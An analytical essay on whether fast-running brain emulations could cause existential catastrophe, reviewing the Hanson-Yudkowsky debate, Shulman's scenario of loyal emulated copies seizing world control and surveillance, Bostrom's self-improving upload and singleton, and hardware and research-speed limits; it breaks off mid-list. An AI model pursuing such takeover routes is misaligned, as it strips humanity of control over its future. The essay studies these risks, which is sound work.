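# Fast-running uploads as an existential risk: hostile singletons and runaway nanotechnology without designed AI

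## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular person's brain into software, so that a computer running the software would think and act as that person does. The copy is called an emulation or upload. No human emulation exists, but since the 1990s a handful of economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied what might happen if one did. Some think it could put humanity's whole future at risk, because whoever ran the first good emulations might take permanent control of the world, or develop self-replicating machines before anyone else could respond.

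The argument has five steps:

1. A project scans a human brain and builds a working emulation of its owner.
2. The emulation runs faster than a biological brain, and the project makes many copies of it.
3. The copies do research, including research on emulation itself, faster than everyone else.
4. The resulting lead gives the project, or the copies, control of the world, or self-replicating machines, or both.
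5. The outcome is bad, and nobody can undo it.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 online exchange in which Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, described most of this chain in a single comment. He imagined a leading nation that controls a large share of the world's computers. It picks a few people for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty, emulates them, and tests the copies to check that they are still loyal. Some copies run military robots and watch the population. Others work at a thousand or a million times human speed to make emulation more efficient. Drawing on billions of person-years of skilled labour, the copies build new infrastructure within days and extend their control to the rest of the planet. Shulman's scenario does not include step 5, because whether the result is bad depends on what the nation and its copies want.

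### Emulation, and what "without full AGI" means

In *Can software suffer?* (2014), Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describes the basic method of uploading, which is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and construct a software model from the scan. A computer then runs the model.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described in more detail what the model would contain. Researchers divide the brain into small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. For each type of unit, they need a rule that gives its next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. A scan of a particular brain shows which units it has, what state each is in, and which connect to which. A computer that applies the rules to all the units should then respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain, even if it gets some details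 wrong. Hanson expected an isolated emulation to go mad, so it would also need at least crude eyes or ears and fingers to interact with the world.

His running example is a contract lawyer. An emulation of her would know contract law from its first moment, and so would every copy, without needing a childhood or training.

Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Existential Risks* that a successful upload would preserve the original mind's consciousness along with its memories, skills and values. For the argument about danger, it is enough that the upload plans, invents and persuades as the original would, whether or not it is conscious.

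The danger could arise "without full AGI" (artificial general intelligence) only in the sense that building an emulation doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A good emulation would itself be an AGI by the usual definition, a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. Hanson compared emulation to porting software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port code without understanding what it does, provided she understands the language it is written in. For an emulation, that language is the behaviour of synapses and cells. The people involved may still not know how billions of these parts add up to a person who can draft a contract.

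So the argument still holds if designed AI, meaning AI that people build or train as such, proves very hard. Hanson had in mind a world where computers match the brain's raw power before anybody knows how to program one to think at a human level. In the 2008 debate Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, put emulations in "the modified-human family" rather than the AI family, and described them as having ordinary human resentments and a tendency to go insane.

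The scenario starts without designed AI but may later produce it. In the same debate, Shulman asked Hanson whether a million sped-up copies, after a subjective century of study, could fail to write a superhuman AI within a month. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, likewise treats loading a brain into a computer as a step towards enhancing it. A narrower version of the argument relies only on speed and copying, so it is harder to dismiss on the grounds that little is known about improving minds.

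### Speed-up factor and subjective time

An emulation's speed-up factor is the number of hours it experiences for each hour that passes outside. Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, so:

subjective time = speed-up factor × outside time

Hanson worked out an example in which uploads run about 260 times faster than humans. Assuming very compact mechanical computers built at molecular scale, he calculated that a human-shaped body 7 mm tall could hold a brain running at that speed and move fast enough to keep up with it. A town of such people might want an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day, so their day would last about five and a half of our minutes. Computers would seem slow to them, and communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger.

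Yudkowsky (2008), in *Total Nano Domination*, used much larger factors, starting at ten thousand and climbing to a million.

| Speed-up factor | Subjective time in one outside hour | Subjective time in one outside day |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 11 days | 8.5 months |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 27 years |
| 100,000 | 11 years | 270 years |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 2,700 years |

Copying also adds labour. A thousand copies at ordinary speed do a thousand years of work in a year, but none of them has more than a year's new experience to draw on. Speed lets one mind learn a great deal in a few hours of outside time. Shulman's question to Hanson combined the two. In it, the emulation studies for a hundred years in eight outside hours, which requires a speedup of about 110,000 times, before splitting into a million copies.

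### Existential risk, singletons and unfriendly aims

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that covered the world for a decade and then fell would be horrible, but it would not be an existential disaster on this definition, because humanity could eventually recover.

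He sorted existential disasters into four classes. Three of them involve "posthumanity", a far more capable successor to the present human condition.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases destructive self-replicating robots |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
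| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, in a very narrow form that leaves out most of what is desirable | An upload that enhances itself takes over the world |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what people value | Fast-copying minds compete until only productive activity is left |

Bostrom ordered the entries within each class by rough probability. Among the bangs, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and accidental misuse sixth. Takeover by an upload came first among the shrieks, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence. He gave none of these a separate probability, and described the ordering of the bangs as a basis for discussion. His figure of at least 25% was for all existential disasters combined.

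His takeover scenario differs a little from the five steps above. An upload is easier to improve than a brain because its owners can run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its structure. Past some point the improved upload finds ways to improve itself, and its successor is even better at doing so. If this happens suddenly, one mind becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly where they were. Bostrom called such a mind a "transcending upload". It might then perfect nanotechnological designs or stop anyone else from uploading. Raw speed contributes, but the scenario depends mainly on the feedback in *intelligence*.

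A world under one such mind would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not be tyrannical, and could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a transcending upload that had taken control.

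A bad singleton lacks the usual correctives because it has no neighbours. When a state today stagnates or turns vicious, other states can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and its reformers can copy better-run countries. Bostrom thought that with good enough surveillance and mind control, a singleton might be stable forever, and that possibility links step 4 to step 5.

"Unfriendly" describes a mind's aims. When Hanson used the word in the 2008 debate for an innovation that let one competitor dominate the rest, Yudkowsky objected that he meant something else by it. A mind could be more powerful than all others and still be friendly, if it did not kill people or order them about. An unfriendly mind has aims that, if achieved, would destroy most of what people value, and it need not hate anyone. Bostrom's egoistical upload, for example, remakes the world to suit its own tastes, and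 everyone else loses whatever those tastes leave out.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making products with machines programmed to position atoms or molecules. K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in his books *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*. For GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, he described a mature version that would use programmable "nanofactories", desktop-sized or larger, that take in common materials made of elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. He added that the concept does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

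The runaway scenarios involve replicators, machines that make complete copies of themselves from materials and energy they can obtain. Bostrom pictured them as bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic matter and could eat or poison the biosphere or block out the sun. A nanofactory, by contrast, does not move on its own, though it may make parts for more nanofactories.

Emulation and nanotechnology could each lead to the other. Bostrom expected a transcending upload to speed up nanotechnology, and he thought nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. In *Total Nano Domination*, nanotechnology comes first and supplies the computers that run the emulations so fast. The order affects which danger is more pressing, because if nanofactories already exist when the first emulation starts running, they can turn a new design into hardware almost at once.

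### How the argument developed

Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* was mostly about economics. He predicted that cheap copying would cause the upload population to explode and wages to collapse, while total wealth rose. He thought that uploads who were well integrated into society would be about as likely to seize power by force as short people are to revolt against tall ones. Bostrom's 2002 paper took a darker view, listing takeover by an upload among the ways humanity could lose its future.

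The two lines of thought met in November 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated "foom" on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Foom was their nickname for one small group improving its own abilities so quickly that it outran the rest of the world. Hanson used emulation as the example he understood best and argued that no project would get far enough ahead. Shulman replied at length. A few days later Yudkowsky combined emulation with nanotechnology in *Total Nano Domination*, though he said he did not believe the scenario, because he expected someone to build an unfriendly AI first. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that groups of copies willing to be deleted for a shared cause would make a singleton easier to form. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) discussed policy and tentatively favoured developing the technology in the open.

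### The disputed steps

These writers agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Hanson accepts that people could copy emulations and run them fast, and that the effects would be enormous.

Step 1 is in doubt because designed AI may arrive first, as Yudkowsky expected, and make the question moot. Step 2 may fail early on. James Miller, another guest in the 2008 debate, guessed that the first emulation might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking, and Yudkowsky agreed that emulations slower than people would give their owners no special advantage. On step 3, Hanson expected large, easy reductions in the cost of emulation at first and slow progress after that, while Shulman expected cheap emulated researchers to sustain the gains.

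Step 4 has drawn the most criticism. Hanson doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead, and he expected information leaks to limit any lead. Shulman replied that organisations quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months. At a speed-up factor of a thousand, three months of outside time is 250 years of subjective time. In a later post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson granted that copies of one person would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but he saw no reason for this to scale up to a single world power. Yudkowsky himself pointed out a gap in the route through nanotechnology, which is that a group with replicators would still need somebody to design weapons or some other means of governing.

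On step 5, Hanson thought self-interest would keep the powerful from wanton destruction, as it mostly has before. Shulman doubted that self-interest would protect people whose labour no longer covered their living costs. He also thought a group with decent aims might use the same lead to disarm the world's dictatorships.

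## How fast an emulation could run

James Miller has guessed that the first emulation might run at a tenth of human speed, whereas the scenarios that worry people involve emulations thinking thousands or millions of times faster than humans. No emulation exists yet to measure. But several groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, and an emulation would face the same limits as their machines. On 2026 hardware, those limits suggest that an emulation would run at about the speed of a living brain, or a few times faster with very good engineering.

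### What the computer does at every step

A brain simulation moves forward in small steps, commonly 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time each. At each step the computer updates every neuron. When a neuron's voltage crosses a threshold, it fires, and the computer delivers a "spike" to the thousands of neurons it connects to, through synapses of different strengths. To keep pace with a living brain, the computer must run 10,000 of these steps a second.

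In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second (10 exaflops) and one to three petabytes of memory. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The simulation needs this much memory because the computer has to store the strength and destination of more than a hundred trillion synapses. They think the main bottlenecks are now memory capacity and the links between processors.

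To run an emulation, processors have to fetch the stored synapses from memory. Chips can usually calculate much faster than they can fetch data, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, often limits the emulation's speed. No single chip can hold a brain, and the neurons on one chip need spikes from neurons on thousands of others, so all the chips have to stay synchronized.

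These limits can waste most of a big machine's capacity. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The 18,432 nodes (separate computers) they used have a combined peak of about 2.2 exaflops, but the simulation sustained about 0.024 exaflops, or roughly 1% of that. One reason is that spikes make very small messages. Theirs averaged 357 bytes, while network links need messages of several thousand bytes to reach full speed. Much of their work went into bundling spikes together to get round this.

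### Why copies are easier to buy than speed

AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* sets out Hanson's rule for how an emulation's cost depends on its speed. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory, since it has the same brain to store. If computing power is the main expense, cost is roughly proportional to speed, and a very slow emulation is very cheap. Speed has little effect on cost if memory is the main expense.

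The rule assumes that extra processors can speed up a single brain. To run a brain twice as fast, the computer must finish each step in half the time. Splitting the neurons among twice as many chips halves the arithmetic each chip must do, but messages take just as long to cross the network. At some point the chips spend most of each step waiting for messages. Extra chips can still run a second copy at the same speed, because the two copies have no spikes to exchange.

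The LineShine runs show the start of this effect. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 made the simulation 3.7 times faster, close to the ideal of four. Doubling the nodes to 18,432 gave a further speedup of only about 1.5 times, because the machine could no longer complete all the communication while it was calculating. The whole-brain run still scaled well up to 18,432 nodes, since each node had twice as many neurons to simulate. It would presumably reach the same limit on a larger machine.

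### An estimate for one human emulation

The most detailed public estimate of what an emulation would cost to run is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder. The author worked with Anthropic's Claude model, which wrote most of the appendices. These contain most of the hardware calculations, and djbinder describes them as rough.

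The estimate starts from a fairly detailed model in Zanichelli and colleagues' report. It divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own voltage, and its synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Updating a synapse takes about eight operations per step, which makes 80,000 a second, and the brain has about 170 trillion synapses:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 × 10⁴ operations a second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

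The neurons themselves add only about 2%. The memo measures hardware in H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip that does about 67 trillion of the relevant operations a second. The chip's headline figures are much higher, but they apply to the dense matrix arithmetic of AI models, which brain simulation can't use. Dividing the total operations needed per second by 67 trillion gives about 209,000 chips. Including more factors changes this estimate a good deal.

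| What the estimate includes | Operations a second | Memory | H100s for one emulation | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, arithmetic only | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 petabytes | 209,000 | Arithmetic |
| The same, counting memory traffic | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 petabytes | 400,000 to 1 million | Memory bandwidth |
| With lasting learning, more efficient updates and lower precision | About 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | Memory capacity |
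| The same, without the weakest synapses | 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 1 to 2 petabytes | 10,000 to 20,000 | Memory capacity |

The main saving in computation comes from updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the updates in the starting model change nothing of interest. When a spike does arrive, the program can calculate in one go how the synapse has drifted since the last one. That takes about 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 a second. But according to the memo's estimate, the whole simulation would run only 10 to 50 times more efficiently, because the neurons still need updating at every step and graphics chips are bad at fetching data scattered across memory.

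After that, arithmetic alone would need only about 5,000 chips. Memory is then the limit, because the computer has to store every synapse, active or not, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 to 40,000 chips cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

The lower part of that range depends on deleting between half and 90% of the synapses, starting with the weakest, to save memory. According to the memo, nobody has validated this in a detailed brain simulation. If a person's knowledge or character depends partly on weak synapses, 40,000 is the safer figure.

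Either way, one emulation would fill one of the world's largest scientific computers. JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine, has 23,536 chips of a slightly newer type, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). The memo uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At 20,000 per emulation, they could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20.

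### The ceiling near five times real time

To run an emulation at N times the speed of a living brain, the computer has to finish each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time in 100/N microseconds. That is 20 microseconds at five times real time and one microsecond at 100 times.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons, and by the memo's calculation, each update takes about 11 microseconds of arithmetic. Running at five times real time leaves nine microseconds per update for spikes and synapses. Ten times real time allows only ten microseconds per update, which is less than the arithmetic alone needs. Ten times as many chips would cut the arithmetic to about 1.1 microseconds and raise the bill to about $400,000 an hour. The emulation still could not reach 100 times real time, which allows only one microsecond per update, because one message across a fast network takes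 about half a microsecond or more on top of the arithmetic.

Combined with Hanson's rule, this makes speed cheaper than copying up to the ceiling. The owner of an emulation has to buy 20,000 chips to get enough memory, and those chips can do more arithmetic than running it in real time requires. Going from one to five times real time therefore costs almost nothing extra, and it cuts the price of an hour of thought from $40,000 to $8,000. Beyond the ceiling, more money mostly buys more copies. Even $8,000 an hour is 40 times what the memo assumes a senior professional costs.

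The figure of five times may be too high. The 11 microseconds covers only arithmetic, but the chip also has to read each neuron's state from memory and write it back. The standard equations for a compartment, published by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley in 1952, have four variables, so a five-compartment neuron has at least 20. At two bytes each, the variables for 4.3 million neurons take up about 170 megabytes, several times more than an H100's fast internal cache can hold. Reading that much from main memory takes nearly 60 microseconds at the bandwidth the memo assumes, and writing it back takes about as long. By this estimate, a straightforward program would run slightly slower than a living brain.

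Programmers can recover some of this. Signals in a brain take time to travel, so a spike may not be due at its destination until many steps after it is sent. In Feng and colleagues' model the average delay was 76 steps. Their software uses that delay to send spikes early, while the processors are busy with other work. A program could also advance a neuron several steps at once when no spike is due to reach it in that time. Some spikes are due at the next step, so the chips never become fully independent, but they don't need to synchronise as tightly as the memo assumes. Five times real time looks like a reasonable guess at what good engineering could achieve, and I would not expect a first attempt to reach it.

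### Speeds that researchers have measured

The best-known measurement at human scale comes from *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version December 2024), in which Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about seven times a second. It took 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second, which was the slowest case and corresponds to the often-quoted figure of 1/120 of real time.

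The team based the model on a scan of one of its own members, but it is not an emulation of him or anybody else. Magnetic resonance imaging showed how strongly small blocks of his brain connect to each other, and the program filled in the individual synapses at random to match. Each simulated neuron is a single point with one voltage. The simulated cortical neurons have about 1,000 inputs each, while real ones may have 10,000. The model leaves out learning and signal delays. It also moves in steps of a millisecond, so it takes a tenth as many steps as the model in djbinder's memo. Even with these simplifications, it ran at least 65 times slower than real time, though on older chips with 16 gigabytes of memory each.

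CerebroSim, the 2026 run on LineShine, has about twice as many synapses. Feng and colleagues report how well it scaled, but not how long a simulated second took, so its speed can't be compared. Their simulation also uses simple neurons and leaves out learning. To save memory, the program can generate each neuron's connections from a random seed whenever the neuron fires, instead of storing them. The connections are the same every time. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation could not use this method, because it has to reproduce a particular person's synapses, which are not random, and change them as she learns.

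Simulations that model each neuron in more detail include far fewer neurons. In 2025 a team that included Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments, and that simulating a second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. The model had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and left out plasticity (the changes in synapses that underlie learning), neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*. A human brain has roughly 9,000 times as many neurons as the model.

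Simulations of small networks can run faster than real time. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of attempts to speed up one standard model of the patch of mammalian cortex under a square millimetre of brain surface. The model has on the order of 100,000 simple neurons and a billion synapses. A fruit fly's brain has a similar number of neurons (about 140,000) but far fewer synapses. In 2018 the fastest machine took 1.8 seconds to simulate one second. By 2023 a single gaming graphics card ran the model at nearly four times real-time speed, and a cluster of 35 FPGAs, chips that engineers can rewire for a particular task, ran it at 20 times real-time speed.

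| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Speed relative to a living brain | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, published 2024 | 86 billion, one point each | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/65 to 1/119 | Learning, signal delays, most inputs to each neuron |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Nearly 10 million, hundreds of compartments each | Fugaku | About 1/32 | Learning, neuromodulators, detailed senses |
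| Patch of cortex, 2023 | About 100,000, one point each | 35 FPGAs | 20 times | Learning, the rest of the brain |
| Smaller version of the patch, 2025 | Fewer than 100,000 | One analogue wafer | 10,000 times | Most of the synapses, the rest of the brain |

The last row comes from BrainScaleS, which has a small electrical circuit for each neuron instead of calculating what the neuron would do. The circuit's voltage follows the same kind of equation as a neuron's, but changes 10,000 times faster. All the circuits work at once, so there are no steps to synchronise. However, every synapse needs its own piece of silicon, and a wafer the size of a dinner plate has only 43 million synapses, too few even for the full cortical patch.

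### What the larger speed-ups assume

The speeds in the risk literature are much higher than any of this. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy of emulations that typically run at about a thousand times human speed. Yudkowsky's range was ten thousand to a million times.

Both authors assumed computers that did not yet exist. Hanson expected his emulation economy sometime in the next century or so, after a long period of hardware progress, and even his earlier figure of 260 times relied on molecular-scale computers. Yudkowsky's fastest speeds depend on nanotechnology, so they cannot be used to explain how emulations would first develop it.

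The table below helps assess whether physics rules these speeds out. It shows how much time each step would have, how far light could travel in that time, and how much power H100s would draw for the neurons' arithmetic alone. The power figures assume that the emulation needs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at normal speed, and that each chip performs 130 trillion lower-precision operations a second and draws 700 watts.

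| Speed-up factor | Time per step | Distance light travels | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 km | 8 megawatts |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m | 160 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 30 m | 1.6 gigawatts |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m | 16 gigawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm | 1,600 gigawatts |

Doing the arithmetic for an emulation at a thousand times human speed would take about 2.3 million H100s and the output of a large power station. A rich company could buy that, but not a network that lets millions of chips exchange spikes every 100 nanoseconds, since a single message on a good modern network takes about 500 nanoseconds.

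At a million times human speed, the power needed comes to nearly half of what the world's power stations produce. The machine would also have to be very compact. Light travels three million times faster than signals in the fastest nerve fibres, which move at only about 100 metres a second, so a computer the size of a brain could in principle pass signals around a million times faster than the brain does. But it would have to fit petabytes of memory into that space and get rid of the heat, and no known way of making chips is close to achieving this.

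Brains also show that present chips are far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Senk and colleagues report that a biological synapse uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules to pass on a signal. Running the reduced cortical patch on BrainScaleS takes up to 12 nanojoules per signal, at least 15,000 times more. However, the brain achieves its efficiency at normal biological speed, without any speed-up.

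### Ways to raise the ceiling

Modeling each neuron as a single point instead of multiple compartments would cut the arithmetic by a factor of around a hundred, by the memo's estimate, but nobody yet knows which kind of model a faithful emulation needs. The simpler model would save little memory, because synapses take up most of it, and would not shorten the time a message takes.

Distillation, which in machine learning means training a small network to imitate a large one, could change these estimates more. Someone could run a slow, detailed emulation, record what it does, and train an ordinary neural network to do the same. In a 2020 study that the memo cites, Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work, hundreds of times fewer than the detailed model needs. A network of that size might fit on a few chips and would not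 have to run in 0.1-millisecond steps, so the calculations above would no longer apply.

A distilled copy might not be the same person as the original. Djbinder thinks a network could probably learn to imitate a few seconds of someone's behaviour at a tolerable cost, but is much less sure it could learn how that person's beliefs and plans develop over months. Learning that might require running the slow original emulation through months or years of subjective time, at tens of thousands of dollars an hour. The argument about danger only requires the copy to be a good researcher and stay loyal, which is an easier standard than being the same person, but nobody has tested whether distillation can meet it.

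Special-purpose chips have performed best so far. Senk and colleagues found that FPGA systems and SpiNNaker, a machine designed for simulating neurons, beat ordinary processors made with similar manufacturing technology. Extending the trend to newer manufacturing, they consider 100 times real time plausible for the cortical patch if communication between chips is fast enough. They think even ten times real time will be difficult for ordinary processors and graphics chips without major progress in algorithms. Starting one batch of work on a graphics chip takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and one popular simulator needs four batches per step, so starting the batches alone uses up the ten microseconds available for each step.

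That projection is for a square millimetre of cortex, and a whole brain is harder because it has long-range connections. At the density of the present BrainScaleS wafer, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would need about four million wafers. The wafer uses a manufacturing process more than twenty years old, so a modern version could be much denser. Long-range signals might also be manageable. If a signal takes ten milliseconds to cross the brain, it must arrive within a microsecond in a machine running 10,000 times faster, and a good network can deliver it in about that time. I know of no fundamental obstacle to building such a machine, but the largest version so far falls short of a square millimetre of cortex. An emulation would also need a way to load a particular person's synapses into analogue circuits that each behave slightly differently.

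Known hardware supports only the lowest of these speeds. No human emulation exists yet, but chips already on sale could probably run one at between a fraction of real time and five times real time. Speeds of 20 to 100 times real time would require special-purpose chips that work on small networks but that nobody has scaled up to a brain. Hanson's thousandfold speedup would require either that kind of hardware on an enormous scale or a successful distillation, and Yudkowsky's millionfold speedup would require computers of a kind that exist only as designs.

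## How much faster emulated researchers would make progress

An emulated biologist who thinks a thousand times faster than her original would not finish her projects a thousand times sooner. She would still have to wait while cells grow, parts arrive and instruments collect data. Let W be the time a project spends on thinking at ordinary human speed, E the time it spends on experiments and construction, and k the speed-up factor. The project then takes

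T = W/k + E

A project that would take people ten years and is 80% thinking has a W of eight years and an E of two. At k = 5, roughly the most that chips now on sale might allow, it takes 8/5 + 2 = 3.6 years. At k = 1,000, the thinking takes three days and the whole project just over two years. At k = 1,000,000, the thinking takes about four minutes, but the project still takes two years.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) states it as follows. If N processors can share a fraction p of a job, the job runs 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast, and never more than 1/(1 − p) times as fast. For the ten-year project, p is 0.8, so the limit is five. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to science with an example in which speeding up 40% of the work ninetyfold makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast.

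Most of the gain comes at low speeds. The ten-year project goes 2.8 times faster at k = 5 and 4.2 times faster at k = 20, and the most it can reach is five times faster. For work like this, hardware limits on speed slow a project less than the huge speedup factors in the risk literature suggest. Those factors make a big difference only when E is very small.

| Share of a ten-year project that is thinking | k = 5 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
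|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 years | 5.05 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 2.1 years | 73 days | 40 days | 37 days |
| 99.9% | 2 years | 40 days | 7 days | 4 days |

### What shrinks the waiting time

The table treats W and E as fixed, but a fast team would plan its work differently. At k = 1,000, two years of waiting is 2,000 subjective years, so it is worth spending a lot of thought to avoid an experiment. If another 40 subjective years of analysis let the team drop half its experiments, the analysis would add 15 days and save a year, bringing the project down to about 1.05 years. No human team would make that trade, because it would spend 40 years to save one. Nobody knows how far extra thought can replace experiments, but today's split between thought and experiment probably overstates how long fast minds would have to wait.

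Simulation helps where scientists already know the equations and solving them takes little computation. But the computer does not speed up with the emulation, so its running time belongs in E. To an emulation at k = 1,000, an eight-hour simulation feels like eleven months.

Running trials in parallel also helps, but it takes more equipment. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a new material fails, out of 1,024 possibilities. With one oven, she can halve the range each round and finish in ten rounds. With 31 ovens, each round divides the range by 32, so two rounds are enough. Finishing in one round takes 1,023 ovens.

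*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI researchers could start by reusing existing data. They might then direct human workers to run more experiments, often in parallel, and later hand the experiments to robots. Emulations could do the same. Once they had parallelised everything they could, extra researchers could do little but wait for experiments that must run one after another.

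Smaller apparatus is faster too. If its parts move at the same speed, a device a tenth the size completes a movement in a tenth of the time. Heat or a dissolved chemical spreads across it in about a hundredth of the time. Smaller apparatus does little to speed up work on a drug for a disease that takes years to develop in a patient.

### Mathematics, software and laboratory science

Mathematics is nearly all thinking, so at k = 1,000 an emulated mathematician could do ten years' work on a proof in under four days, not counting any long computer calculations.

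Software tests vary more in how long they take. A programmer can test a small program in seconds, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. They count slow processes like this among the things that could hold back AI research even after AI does all of it.

Research on emulation itself is a special case because one of its main experiments, running a modified emulation to see whether it stays sane, speeds up with k. A trial lasting six subjective months takes 37 days at k = 5 and about four hours at k = 1,000. This strengthens the argument for danger, because emulation is the first thing a project would want its emulations to study, and they would do relatively little waiting in that research. They would still have to wait for new brain scans and chips.

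Laboratory science has the longest waits. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) compares an economics project with the design of a cancer drug. The economist has to get approval from the US Census, go to a secure data centre, write and run the analysis, and get the results cleared for release. The drug designers have to identify a mutation, work out the structure and function of a protein, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound on cells, animals and people. Even without laboratory work, the economist has to wait for officials who work at human speed.

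Jones models research as a set of interdependent tasks, so slow tasks hold up fast ones. In his model, making research machines 1% better speeds up progress by 1% times their share of the research budget. That share falls as the machines improve, because more of the money goes to the tasks that are still slow. Cheap emulated thought would presumably have the same effect, so that a drug company with unlimited chemists, for example, would spend most of its budget on trials.

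### One fast mind or many copies

A project that can't make its emulation any faster can still add copies, but N copies can divide only the thinking that they can do at the same time. If W₁ is the thinking that has to happen in sequence and W₂ is the rest, the formula becomes

T = (W₁ + W₂/N)/k + E

Suppose two of the eight years of thinking in the earlier example have to happen in sequence. A thousand copies at ordinary speed would need just over four years to finish the project. One emulation at k = 5 would need 3.6 years, and a thousand at k = 5 would need 2.4.

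In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that research is harder to divide than production because a second team that produces the same blueprint adds nothing, while a second factory that makes the same goods adds to output. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

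Members of a large team also have to talk to each other. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases communication overhead quadratically. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost half a million.

Copies would avoid some of this. Each would start with everything the original knew about the project, so nobody would need to train them. Trammell expects a large one-time gain of this kind from AI researchers, which can start with identical knowledge and share their notes. But he points out that identical researchers have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. An emulation project could scan several people with different training, although that would make it harder to pick only the most loyal.

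In a small experiment with AI systems, *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated laboratory with three that worked in parallel and shared their results. The single laboratory wrote 40 papers for $92 and reached an accuracy of 78.2% on the task it was trying to improve. The three wrote 120 papers for about $280 and reached 79.8%. They reached intermediate scores sooner, but sometimes duplicated each other's experiments. We can infer little from three laboratories about how a million copies would do.

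### Shulman's feedback model

So far k and N have stayed fixed while the emulations worked. In Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), the emulations study how to make emulation cheaper, so the project can run more of them on the same computers. His model has three quantities:

- s is the research done so far on improving emulation, in researcher-years.
- h is the amount of computing hardware the project has.
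- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which depends on s.

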